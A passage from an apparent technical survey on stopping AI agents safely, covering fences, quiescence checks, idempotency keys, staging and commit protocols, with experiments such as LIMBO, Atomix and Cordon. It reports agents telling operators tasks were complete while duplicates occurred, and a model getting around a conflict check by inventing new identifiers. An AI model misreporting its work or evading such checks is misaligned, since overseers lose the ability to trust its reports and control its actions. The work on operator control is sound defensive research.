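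Zhu and Wang defend this design because no protocol could truthfully guarantee to stop all remote work, since some of it will already have passed its commit point when the cancellation arrives. It is a mistake to treat the acknowledgement as proof that the work has ended.

### Fences

A fence moves the refusal to the service that would carry out the action. It usually relies on an epoch number, a counter that goes up whenever the operator retires an agent's authority. For the kettle refunds, it would work like this:

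1. The shop starts the agent in epoch 7. Every request, queued job and credential that comes from the agent carries the number 7.
2. To stop the agent, the operator raises the epoch to 8 in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can issue new authority under epoch 7.
3. The operator's software notifies the payment service, which saves a rule to reject anything from the agent's task with a number below 8.
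4. The worker takes refund 81 from the queue and sends it with the number 7. The payment service compares the number with its rule and rejects the refund.
5. If the shop wants a corrected agent to take over, it issues new authority under epoch 8, and the fence lets that agent's requests through.

The third step is essential, as Zhu and Wang showed in tests that used the same worker and the same action, which the worker had already scheduled before anyone intervened. When they only sent a cancellation, the worker acknowledged it, but the action still went through. The action also went through when they raised the epoch without installing a fence. When they raised the epoch and installed a fence, the protected service rejected the action.

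The service must compare the numbers in the same indivisible step that commits the action. If it checked refund 81 and paid it a moment later, the operator could install the fence in between and wrongly believe the refund was blocked. In Zhan and colleagues' smart home, a gateway prevents this by rechecking each action while holding a lock that a stop command also needs, so the action and the stop command cannot run at the same time.

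A fence also has to survive a restart of the service, and every process must check the current rule rather than an old copy. Zhu and Wang tested the first requirement by rebuilding the service's records from disk, and the other with a second process that had opened those records before the stop. The late action was rejected in both tests.

Fences don't undo earlier calls, and they don't take effect instantly. The 80 refunds that went out before the stop remain, as does any refund the service accepts while the stop command is on its way. In Zhan and colleagues' main tests, the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took at least about 2.3 seconds.

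Every process that does work for the agent also has to include the number in its calls. If the refund worker logs in to the payment service with its own permanent credential and leaves out the number, the service can't distinguish the agent's refunds from those that staff ordered. The same applies to a subagent that buys something through its own account.

A fence can also do harm if it stops an agent between two steps that belong together. For example, if the fallback script for the meeting with only some of its invitations sent uses the agent's authority, the fence will block the script's warning to the two invitees as well as the remaining invitations. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue after a stop if it switches, in one indivisible step, to another current authority that is sufficient by itself. A simpler precaution is to give the fallback script its own authority from the start, limited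 to sending that warning.

### Proving that nothing is left

An operator can install a fence at one payment service, but an agent may have used a dozen services, and the operator will want to know whether it has stopped everywhere. Zhu and Wang call the property they want to certify "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the source of the agent's authority, such as a manager's permission to issue refunds. Retired authority is quiescent when every service that could act on it has a fence against it, there is an exact record of what each service accepted before its fence, and no remaining job, credential or message can use the authority for anything new. Programs can still be running at that point, and quiescence doesn't undo what the services already accepted.

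Their main example shows why the usual signs that an agent has stopped don't prove, even together, that its authority is spent. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator then receives a successful reply to a cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can use it to turn the reservation into a purchase. The reply covers only one task, the revocation one token and the exit one process, and the purchase no longer depends on any of them.

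Shutting down the remote worker would prevent the purchase, but it could also stop jobs the worker is doing for someone else. Zhu and Wang therefore trace which authority each job actually relies on. A job may continue under a different authority only after a fresh check and an explicit switch; relabelling it is not enough.

Even if every service reports that it has no work left, a message may still be in transit between them. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. To catch such messages, each transfer gets a unique identifier when it is sent, and the operator's software must match it with exactly one ending: the receiver accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing the number of messages sent and received would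 not work, because one lost message and one duplicate could cancel out.

The final check can give three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and nothing can still use the retired authority. "Not quiescent" means that the check found something specific that can still use it, or an action that got past a fence. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. If the check finds a problem and the evidence also has gaps, the verdict is "not quiescent". Waiting alone never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

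Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 17 cases:

| What happened | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The operator relied on a cancellation receipt | 2 | False stop: the late action went through |
| The operator retired the authority but installed no fence | 1 | Not quiescent |
| A job or message was still open | 2 | Not quiescent |
| The operator retired the authority and installed a fence, including after a restart and with an outdated process | 4 | Quiescent |
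| The work switched to other valid authority | 1 | Quiescent |
| The service accepted two actions before the fence and recorded both | 1 | Quiescent |
| The service was opaque or its fence was missing | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Someone repeated a certificate request, or presented invalid authority or records | 4 | Exact repeat honored, invalid attempts rejected |

All 17 came out as Zhu and Wang expected. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. But the tests ran on one local system with simulated actions and no outside services. They are good evidence that the rules work as designed, but they don't show whether a bank or an airline could supply what the rules need.

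Zhu and Wang call a service opaque if it offers no reliable way to look up remaining work, no fence, no guaranteed expiry and no final receipt. Such a service can never receive the first verdict. After a kill, one copy of the service might have dropped the agent's last job while another will run it tonight. If both return the same answers to every query the operator can make, any rule that certifies the first copy will also wrongly certify the second. Waiting until morning doesn't help, because the job could equally be due tomorrow night.

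This matters for subagents run by other companies. A2A's principle of "opaque execution" lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. A company can keep those details private and still provide a fence and final receipts, but a reply to a cancellation request can't replace either.

An agent can still be kill-safe when it uses an opaque service, but the designer has to assume that a job left there may or may not run, and send the service only jobs for which either outcome is acceptable. That rules out a $40,000 bank transfer but probably allows an order for printer paper.

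## Calls that can be repeated safely

A fence stops requests that arrive after it, but it doesn't show whether an earlier request went through. If an agent dies while charging $40 to a customer's card, its successor may be unable to determine whether the customer has paid. One solution is to make the charge safe to repeat. The successor can then send it again, and the customer pays only once whether or not the first attempt went through.

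A call that can be repeated safely is called idempotent. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), defines an operation as idempotent if applying it many times has the same result as applying it once.

### Natural, conditional and keyed calls

Some calls are idempotent by nature. Repeatedly setting a support ticket's status to "closed" leaves it closed, but repeating a call that adds a comment produces another comment each time. In HTTP, the protocol that most web services use, PUT (which stores something at a given address) and DELETE are idempotent, but POST, which typically creates something new, is not.

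A naturally idempotent call is safe to repeat only if nothing has changed in between. Suppose an agent closes a ticket and dies, and the customer then reopens the ticket because the fault has come back. If a restarted agent closes it again to be safe, the new complaint disappears from the queue.

A conditional call can be repeated safely because it goes through only if the record is still in the state the agent expects, as in "close the ticket if it is at version 7". The first call raises the version to 8, so a repeat fails. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) dropped or delayed a test service's replies, and agent software with no protection against repeats sent the requests again. In each batch of 50 tests, the service sent all 16 alerts and made all 17 ticket updates more than once. It made each of the 17 conditional changes only once, because the second attempt no longer met the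 condition.

A failed condition can be hard to interpret. If the ticket is now at version 8, the agent's first attempt or a colleague's edit may have raised the version, so a restarted agent has to read the ticket to find out which. Many calls, such as sending an email, also have no version number or anything else to attach a condition to.

For those calls, the caller can send an idempotency key, an identifier it generates for a single operation, such as a long random number. The service carries out the operation for each key at most once.

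### How a service handles a key

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explain how the payment company treats keys in version 1 of its programming interface. For the $40 charge, the rules work like this:

1. The harness sends the charge with a new key. Stripe charges the card and saves its reply alongside the key.
2. If the same request arrives again with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply and leaves the card alone.
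3. If the key arrives with a different amount, Stripe returns an error.
4. If the key arrives while the first request is still running, Stripe reports a conflict. The caller should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge.
5. Once the key is at least 24 hours old, Stripe may delete it. A later request with that key counts as new and can charge the card again.

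The last rule makes a late retry dangerous. Stripe tells callers who still have no answer after 24 hours to stop retrying, with either the old key or a new one, and to look up what happened instead. The window varies: Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives only 30 minutes, while version 2 of Stripe's interface allows 30 days. If an agent dies on Friday evening and nobody restarts it until Monday, only the 30-day window is still open.

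A saved reply can also be unhelpful. If the first attempt at a charge ends in an internal server error, the charge may still have gone through, but version 1 of Stripe's API returns the saved error to every retry. Repeating the call does no harm, but the caller has to look up the charge to find out whether it went through. In version 2, a retry makes Stripe finish the failed work if it can and return an updated reply.

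The draft by Jena and colleagues, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, would give services a common format for keys. The current version, 08, is dated October 22, 2026 and expires on April 25, 2027. The draft defines separate errors for a missing key, a key reused with different content and a key whose first request is still running. It requires services to publish their rules on keys, including any expiry policy, but sets no minimum lifetime for keys.

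The draft doesn't yet settle what a service should return to a retry. The previous version of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) had a service return the result of the completed operation, whether success or error. The new version calls for a response "consistent with the request being completed according to the user's intent", and lists this wording as still open for discussion. The looser wording seems to let a service finish failed work on a retry, but callers know less about what to expect.

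A key also has no effect if the service ignores it. Jena and colleagues warn that a caller can't assume a service will respect a key unless it knows the service's rules. They list 19 organizations and projects that use keys in some form, most of them in payments or banking.

### Why checking first can fail

Without a key, a careful agent that gets a timeout will look for the charge and send it again only if it isn't there. Li proves that this strategy can't always work.

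When a request to charge the card times out, the network may have lost it, in which case it will never run, or it may be stuck in a queue and run later. Until it runs, every lookup shows no charge in either case, so an agent that acts only on what it observes must behave the same way in both.

In the first world, the agent can complete its task only by sending the charge again. Suppose it always does so within ten minutes, and that in the second world the stuck request takes twenty minutes to run. During the first ten minutes, the agent sees exactly what it saw in the first world, so it sends the charge again. The stuck request later runs too, and the customer pays twice.

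The same argument works for any deadline. If the agent always completes the task within time T in the first world, and new charges take time λ to show up in lookups, then any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate in the second world. Smarter reasoning doesn't help, because the agent has no information about which world it is in. It can refuse to send the charge again, but then the customer in the first world never pays.

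A key removes the problem because the stuck request and the repeat both carry it. The service charges the card for whichever arrives first and answers the other with the saved result, so it charges the card at most once. If the agent keeps sending the request until it gets an acknowledgment, the service charges the card exactly once.

Li proves that this works even when the network delivers a request twice. It also works for a batch that stops halfway, as long as the service resumes a repeated batch where it stopped. However, the proof assumes that the service never carries out two requests with the same key, no matter how far apart they arrive. A service that deletes keys after 30 minutes guarantees this only for requests that arrive within that time.

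### The LIMBO experiments

Li measured how often agents make such duplicates in LIMBO, a simulated company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent announces a product release on two platforms, opens a ticket and emails a summary. Each task requires the agent to perform every action exactly once.

The services have realistic limits. Only billing and one of the social platforms accept keys. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one platform has no way to list posts. An agent can wait, or ask a simulated human operator who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

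LIMBO has twelve fault modes:

- Four are timeouts. The request never ran, ran but lost its reply, runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs between 40 seconds and two hours after.
- Two are internal server errors, one for a request that ran and one for a request that didn't.
- In another, a batch times out after the service has carried out half of it.
- In another, the network delivers a successful request twice, and the agent sees no error at all.
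- The other four are clear refusals: a temporary failure, a rate limit, a lasting outage and a renamed field.

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, using a minimal harness and three in real use: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. A ledger recorded everything the services did. Any extra execution counted as a duplicate, even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has still paid twice.

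The six strongest models did well when a lookup could show what had happened, and badly when it couldn't:

| What happened to the request | Episodes with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It ran, but the service reported an internal error | 8% |
| It was still in flight when the agent saw a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

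Two weaker models made duplicates in 18% of the lost-reply cases and 47% of the misleading-error cases.

The strong models nearly always checked before repeating a request that had timed out. This prevented duplicates when the reply had been lost, but not when the request was still in flight. When agents repeated an in-flight request within a minute of the timeout, 69% of 297 episodes ended in a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least 60 seconds before repeating the request also made a duplicate. Almost all of these were using a service with slow lookups and had waited for the documented lookup delay, counted from the timeout, but they couldn't know when the request itself would run.

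Agents made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a write had gone through. Across the faults in which the request ran, the strong models duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't look up, compared with 28% of those they could look up immediately and 31% of those with slow lookups. They asked the operator in 87% of cases when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted an out-of-date answer. The comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because Li's operator always knew whether the write had gone through.

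Most of the final reports wouldn't have alerted an operator to the duplicates. Of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment with at least one duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. An operator cleaning up after an agent should therefore check the services' own records.

Results may be worse with real instructions, which may not ask for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed the sentence asking for this, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for requests in flight.

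### Keys on every write

Li then changed the services so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key, and described the new option to the agents, but changed nothing else. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests in flight and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

The remaining in-flight duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In 432 cases, an agent repeated an in-flight request with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate, because adding a key on the retry can't protect against an original sent without one. In two cases, the agent changed the key, for example by appending "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. A harness could prevent this by fixing one key for each intended action and replacing any other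 key the model supplies.

Li also tested software that sat between the agent and the services, attached keys automatically, and checked before repeating a write. When every write accepted a key, this software raised the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once to 99%. With the original services, even a hypothetical helper that could see requests in flight reached only 87%, mainly because nothing on the agent's side can stop the network from delivering a keyless request twice.

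Some safeguards led to more duplicates. Software that automatically repeated failed requests cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because it turned every lost reply into a duplicate before the model saw an error. With the original services, the checking software also displayed a notice that it would check before any identical retry. One strong model, GPT-6 Sol, then asked the operator about in-flight requests in only 3% of episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate on those requests rose from 50% to 71%.

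In Li's analysis, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation for faults that a lookup could resolve. For requests in flight and double deliveries, the tool contract accounted for 81% of it. The harness made almost no difference in either case, which matters when deciding who should build the protection.

### Waiting instead of using keys

Li's proof doesn't rule out a solution in which the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in flight, waits that long plus the lookup delay, and then checks whether the request ran. Li tested several waiting times, first with requests that always ran after 90 seconds and then with delays spread between 40 seconds and two hours. Times in the table are simulated minutes per episode.

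| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly once, 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, few keys | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Agent decides, keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
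| Software attaches keys on every write | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

When the delay was short and fixed, waiting two minutes worked slightly better than using keys, because agents sometimes misused the keys. Waiting is a good method if a service guarantees that it will finish or drop every request within two minutes, but few services publish such a limit, and none of LIMBO's do.

When delays varied, 18% of the requests took more than an hour to run, so even an hour's wait wasn't long enough. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait will sometimes be too short if the delays have no upper limit.

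### When the agent has died

LIMBO injects network faults but never kills an agent, so its agents can remember which key they sent. Both of Li's proofs still apply after a kill, because they depend on what a service's answers can reveal, and a restarted agent has no more information than the killed one had. The success rates for keys may not hold after a kill, because the restarted agent may no longer have the key.

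The harness therefore has to save the key to disk before it sends the request. Stripe likewise tells developers to save a key if they may need to retry after a restart. The harness should also save the exact request, because a model asked to write an invoice description again may word it differently, and Stripe would reject the changed request.

Alternatively, the harness can derive the key from something that still exists after the agent is killed. Stripe suggests a shopping cart's identifier, and Khan suggests a name for the action that includes the order number. A restarted harness can then derive the same key even if it has lost all its records. Khan warns against relying on an identifier from the agent framework without testing it first, because some frameworks may issue a new one when they repeat a step.

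Asking the model for the key is a poor choice. Trofimov and Novikov cite an experiment from *When to Cross the Rubicon* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) in which agents made up a new key in 29 of 66 crash recoveries. In Trofimov and Novikov's small pilot with one local model, the software reported a conflict three times when the model repeated finished work. Each time, the model got around the conflict by inventing a new identifier.

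The harness could instead compute a key from the content of the call, so that identical calls get identical keys. Trofimov and Novikov checked this method against their recorded runs and found that the strictest version would have caught 100 of the 132 harmful writes but also matched 250 writes that the tasks required. The content of a call doesn't show whether repeating it is a mistake. An agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again, and a second $40 charge may be for a second sale.

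Someone who understands the service has to decide what makes two calls the same. In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), each tool's description lists the fields that form the key. For the $40 charge, it would make sense to use the order number rather than the amount alone.

To test recovery, Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses and crashed the software that runs an agent's calls, at set points before and after an action took effect. The full system kept a record of each action, sent a stable key and checked with the service after a restart. It repeated no actions in 200 crash and replay tests, while each simpler system repeated 117.

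When Xu turned off only the check after a restart, there were still no duplicates, but the software couldn't determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that came just after the action. This is partly by design, because the software reports an unfinished action as ambiguous when a repeat request arrives. Li's proof implies that sending the action again with the same key should have settled these cases. The full system handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. All of these tests ran on single machines against a test service, so they are weak evidence of how a real provider would behave.

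The best way to recover depends on how long ago the agent was killed. Two minutes later, the request may still be in progress, so a lookup is unreliable, but the service still has the idempotency key. A few days later, the request has probably run or failed, so a lookup is much more reliable, but the key may have expired. The harness should therefore save the time of the first attempt with the key, so that after a restart it can stop repeating the request once the service no longer keeps the key.

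Repeating a call is also the wrong way to check whether an action happened if nobody wants it any more. Suppose an operator kills an agent because it is charging the wrong customers. Resending the last charge would show whether it went through, but if it hadn't, the repeat would charge another wrong customer. The operator needs a read-only lookup instead. The harness can make this easier by attaching its own identifier to each charge, as Stripe recommends, so that the operator can match the charges to the agent's records.

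Idempotence doesn't complete a sequence of actions that stops halfway. If an agent dies after sending two of five meeting invitations, idempotency keys let a successor send all five without anyone receiving a duplicate, but if there is no successor, the other three are never sent.

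## Staging changes and committing them in one step

With staging, an agent writes all five meeting invitations as drafts that nobody else can see. A later step, called the commit, sends them. If the agent dies while drafting, it leaves a few unsent drafts for someone to delete.

### Where changes can wait

Staging is most developed for files. In a copy-on-write file system, an agent reads the real files, but when it changes one, the system saves the changed version elsewhere and shows it only to the agent. If the agent deletes a file, the system hides it from the agent but keeps the original.

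In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and built YoloFS, a file system of this kind. To test it, they wrote 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a packaging script that deleted the source code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in eight of the projects. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behavior, but the changes were still staged, so a user could reject them.

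Containers, which give a program its own view of the file system, often stage changes through OverlayFS, a Linux file system. But if the operator connects the container to a folder on the host machine, changes in that folder take effect immediately.

Staging files takes little time. Wang and Zheng (*Fork, Explore, Commit*, 2026) measured their own file system, BranchFS, which gives an agent separate branches of the same files. Zhong and colleagues compared BranchFS with YoloFS and OverlayFS on programming work. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives figures for older snapshot tools.

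| Method | What it preserves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Files | 3.5 extra seconds to commit over 100,000 files, otherwise as fast as an ordinary file system |
| OverlayFS | Files | 18% slower than YoloFS on the same job |
| BranchFS | Files | 0.3 milliseconds to create a branch and 2.1 to commit 1 MB, but over 2 minutes added to a 20-second build |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 10–100 milliseconds to save, up to a second to restore |
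| Firecracker virtual machine snapshot | Memory of running programs | 0.2–2 seconds to save, 0.1–0.7 to restore |

An agent's files and running programs have to match. *DeltaBox* points out that some coding agents reset only their files, so a program the agent started may keep running with data that no longer matches the files. After a kill, the simplest option is to discard the whole sandbox, including its running programs.

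Taking a snapshot differs from staging because the risky command still runs on the real files. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes software that copies the current state, runs the command and restores the copy if the command reports an error. If the power fails midway through the command, the real files stay half changed until somebody restores the copy.

An agent can keep its source code changes on a branch in Git, the most widely used version-control system. The main version stays the same until someone merges the branch. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, Git doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often contain secrets or large data sets. The agent can also delete the folder that contains Git's history.

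A database transaction hides a group of changes from other users until the program commits them. If the program stops before then, the database discards them. Transactions suit work that takes seconds, because an open one can lock records that other people need. For longer jobs, some services can branch a whole database so the agent can work on a copy. Merging the copy back is harder, because the original will have changed in the meantime.

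Messages can wait as drafts or in an outbox, a list of things to send that a separate program works through after the commit.

In each medium, a kill before the commit should leave only staged changes that can be thrown away. But in Wang and Zheng's design, the original files become read-only while branches of them exist, so a dead agent's branch could stop everyone else from editing those files until somebody discards the branch. Staging also only covers changes made through it. BranchFS doesn't hold back network traffic, so if a script edits a file and charges a card, the card is charged even if the edit is never committed.

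### The danger moves into the commit

Some changes can be committed in a single step. On Linux, for example, a program can write a new settings file under a temporary name and then rename it over the old one. Other programs that open the file get either the old version or the new one, never a mixture. For this to hold after a power cut too, the program has to make sure the new contents are on the disk before it renames the file.

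A tool can commit a larger change by moving a pointer. A website's operator can put the new version in its own folder and then redirect one link from the old folder to the new one. A Git merge works similarly, because a branch is a name that points to the latest version, and the merge moves it to the new one. Killing the agent just before or just after the switch leaves either the whole old version or the whole new one in place.

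Many commits that look like one step are a series of copies. YoloFS applies changes one path at a time, so a crash during those 3.5 seconds could leave a project with some new files and some old ones. BranchFS's commit does all the deletions first and then copies the changed files, although Wang and Zheng describe it as atomic. Their tests measure its speed and don't include a crash between those two steps.

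It helps if the agent doesn't run the commit. In YoloFS, the user starts the commit from a separate program, so killing the agent can't interrupt it, though a power cut still can.

Committing changes to several independent services is harder. Suppose an agent moves a customer to a new plan, which means changing the billing system, the accounts database and a mailing list. Even if it stages all three changes, it has to commit them one at a time, and it can be killed after the first or second commit. With n services there are n − 1 such partial states, and a kill during a call can also leave it unclear whether that change was committed.

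Staging still makes these states much shorter. If the agent spends an hour on the customer's move and changes each system as it goes, the three systems may disagree for most of that hour. If it stages everything and each commit takes half a second, they disagree for about one second. A kill at a random moment is then thousands of times less likely to happen while they disagree. But kills aren't random, because operators often stop an agent when they see it make a mistake, and with staging, other people first see a mistake when the commit begins.

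A common way to close the gap is a transactional outbox, which commits the decision first and carries it out afterwards. In one database transaction, the shop saves the new plan and a list of the calls it still has to make. A separate program then makes each call with an idempotency key, retrying until it succeeds. If the agent dies before the transaction commits, nothing happens, and if it dies afterwards, the other program still makes the calls. The outbox fails if a service permanently rejects its call, for example because the hotel in a travel booking is full.

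### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit deals with refusals by getting every service's agreement before any of them acts. A program called the coordinator runs it. For a flight and a hotel, it would work like this:

1. The coordinator sends the airline and the hotel a request to prepare. Each checks that it can make the booking, saves the details, sets the seat or room aside and replies yes. After that, neither may back out on its own.
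2. If both reply yes, the coordinator saves a decision to commit and sends it to them. If either refuses or fails to answer, the coordinator saves a decision to cancel and sends that instead.

If a participant crashes after replying yes, it can restart, ask for the decision and carry it out. But both companies can get stuck if the coordinator crashes after they have replied yes and before either hears the decision. The airline can't release the seat, because the coordinator may have decided to commit and told the customer so. It can't confirm the seat either, because the coordinator may have decided to cancel, perhaps because the hotel's reply arrived too late. Asking the hotel doesn't help if the hotel is waiting too. The seat and the room stay off sale until the coordinator restarts or staff at the two companies resolve the booking manually.

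A harness should therefore never be the coordinator, because a hard kill would then tie up other companies' seats and rooms. The coordinator should be a separate service that keeps its records on several machines. Even then, the method works only if every participant supports the prepare step. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) note in *Atomix* that ordinary web services, mail servers and file systems don't. Some companies offer something similar, a hold that expires and frees the seat if the coordinator disappears.

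### Holding the email until the booking settles

Mohammadi and colleagues built Atomix, software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles side effects in different ways. In their main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation to the traveler. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

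Only the email is staged in this example. If Atomix itself dies after reserving the hotel, the reservation stands until someone cancels it.

Atomix groups related calls into a transaction T. It records R(T), the set of everything the transaction read or might change, and gives the transaction a number e(T) that marks its place in the order of work. When all the calls have returned, the controlling software seals the transaction, so that nothing can join it. Atomix may then release the held effects only if

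frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

The frontier of a resource is a counter. The controlling software raises it to a given number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches the resource has committed or aborted. If transaction 5 is changing the flight on a booking and transaction 6 is due to email the itinerary, the email waits until transaction 5 has finished. If the flight changed, the itinerary in transaction 6 is out of date, so Atomix aborts and restarts that transaction.

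This rule causes delays when agents die. If the agent behind transaction 5 hangs, the frontier stops moving, and later work on the same booking can't proceed until the controlling software stops waiting for the agent. When Mohammadi and colleagues stopped the frontier on purpose, all 200 of their test transactions waited, and when they advanced it too early, all 200 committed out of order.

They also made tool calls fail at random, such as before the action or after it but before the reply. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and handled customer requests for a simulated shop. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or half-finished changes. In a separate experiment, the workflow failed or changed course before its email should have gone out, and the researchers counted the emails that were sent anyway.

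| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls fail | Clean success, 30% of calls fail | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore saved progress and replay | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Undo the completed steps | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel code for each tool | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each success rate comes from only 30 tasks, so the difference between 57% and 53% is a single task. The email results are much clearer. Undoing steps can't recall a message, and replaying them can send it again. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix wasn't just blocking everything. But its protection depends on a developer labeling each tool correctly. With the email tool labeled as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails were sent.

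These experiments make calls fail while Atomix keeps running. There is less evidence about what happens when Atomix itself is killed. In small tests with a local database, Mohammadi and colleagues stopped Atomix at four points, 50 times each. The effect never happened when Atomix stopped before it, and was neither lost nor repeated when Atomix stopped after it. They do not claim "full crash-safe exactly-once" execution, and they tested protection against duplicates only within a single process. Atomix also has to release effects one after the other when a transaction ends with both an email and a bank transfer. If the transfer keeps failing after the email has been sent, Atomix stops and records which of the two went through.

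### A commit that can recover from a crash

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, published in June 2026, give more detail on what should happen after a crash. Their software, also called Cordon, applies an agent's file changes to a private copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. Its condition for committing a transaction T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

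Cordon may commit an agent's staged work only if the work as a whole passes its checks, every outside effect, such as a message, is still pending, and Cordon can still reverse the local writes and deletions. The checks are based on what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the system's policy allows at the moment of the commit. If an operator withdraws the agent's permission at 2:00, work that the agent staged at 1:55 should fail the check at 2:01.

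Before committing, Cordon saves a manifest of everything it is about to change or send. After a crash, it checks how far the transaction got.

| State at the crash | What Cordon does on restart |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no record that a command ran | Cancels the transaction |
| Partway through running commands | Asks a person to review it |
| Checking the finished work | Checks again |
| Manifest saved, commit unfinished | Finishes if the files still match the manifest, otherwise rolls back |
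| Message waiting in the outbox | Keeps it waiting |
| Message already dispatched | Doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed |

Hard kills will probably fall in the second row most often, because agents spend much of their time running commands. Cordon requires a person to step in there because it can't prove how far the commands got. That takes somebody's time but shouldn't harm anyone else, as long as the commands had no way around the private copy and the outbox. An operator who doesn't need the work could throw it away.

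The fourth row relies on a restart, so a crash during a commit can leave files half updated until Cordon runs again. That is acceptable if a monitoring service restarts Cordon within seconds, but much less so if Cordon runs on a laptop that someone has just closed.

Chen and colleagues mostly tested whether Cordon catches dangerous work before it commits. They wrote 45 workflows in which the danger showed only across several steps, such as reading a password and later sending a summary that contained it. Without protection, the agent completed the dangerous action in all 45. Methods modeled on existing defenses stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The workflows closely match the risks Cordon checks for, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar ones.

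The rollback tests are more relevant to killing an agent. In five scripted failures, repeated three times each, Cordon discarded the bad work in a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could continue in none of the trials.

### What staging does to the agent's work

Staging changes doesn't seem to make agents worse at their tasks. An agent solved 90% of a set of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it solved all of a set of command-line tasks both with and without Cordon. On the 45 risky workflows, Cordon raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved everything.

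Staging may even improve the agent's work. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) defines an agentic transaction as a limited series of steps toward a task, which commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise the software rolls back the intermediate effects or compensates for them. The paper's data-analysis agent explores the data, runs code and checks the result. If the check fails, the software discards that attempt and tries again, so later steps never use it.

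On 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code running on the same model. With a stronger model, the gap was smaller, at 77.4% against 74.2%. The agent took more than twice as many coding steps, and with the stronger model it cost $0.61 per task instead of $0.12. On one group of tasks, the agent's score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when Sun and colleagues let failed attempts affect later steps.

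None of these experiments involved killing the agent, but they give even developers who rarely think about kills a reason to adopt staging, because it also stops an agent from building on its own mistakes.

### Who may commit once the agent is gone

A killed agent can't commit its staged changes, so someone else has to decide what to do with them. YoloFS never allows an agent to commit its own changes. The user commits them, discards them or leaves them staged for later. The sandbox in *Sandlock* (2026) offers the same three choices after it exits. Leaving the changes staged is useful after a kill, since they may be the best record of what the agent was trying to do.

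A program should automatically commit a killed agent's work only if the agent had finished it. If the agent had drafted only three of the five invitations, an outbox that sent every draft would invite only some of the guests, which staging is supposed to prevent. Atomix's seal is a good safeguard here, because an unsealed transaction can't commit.

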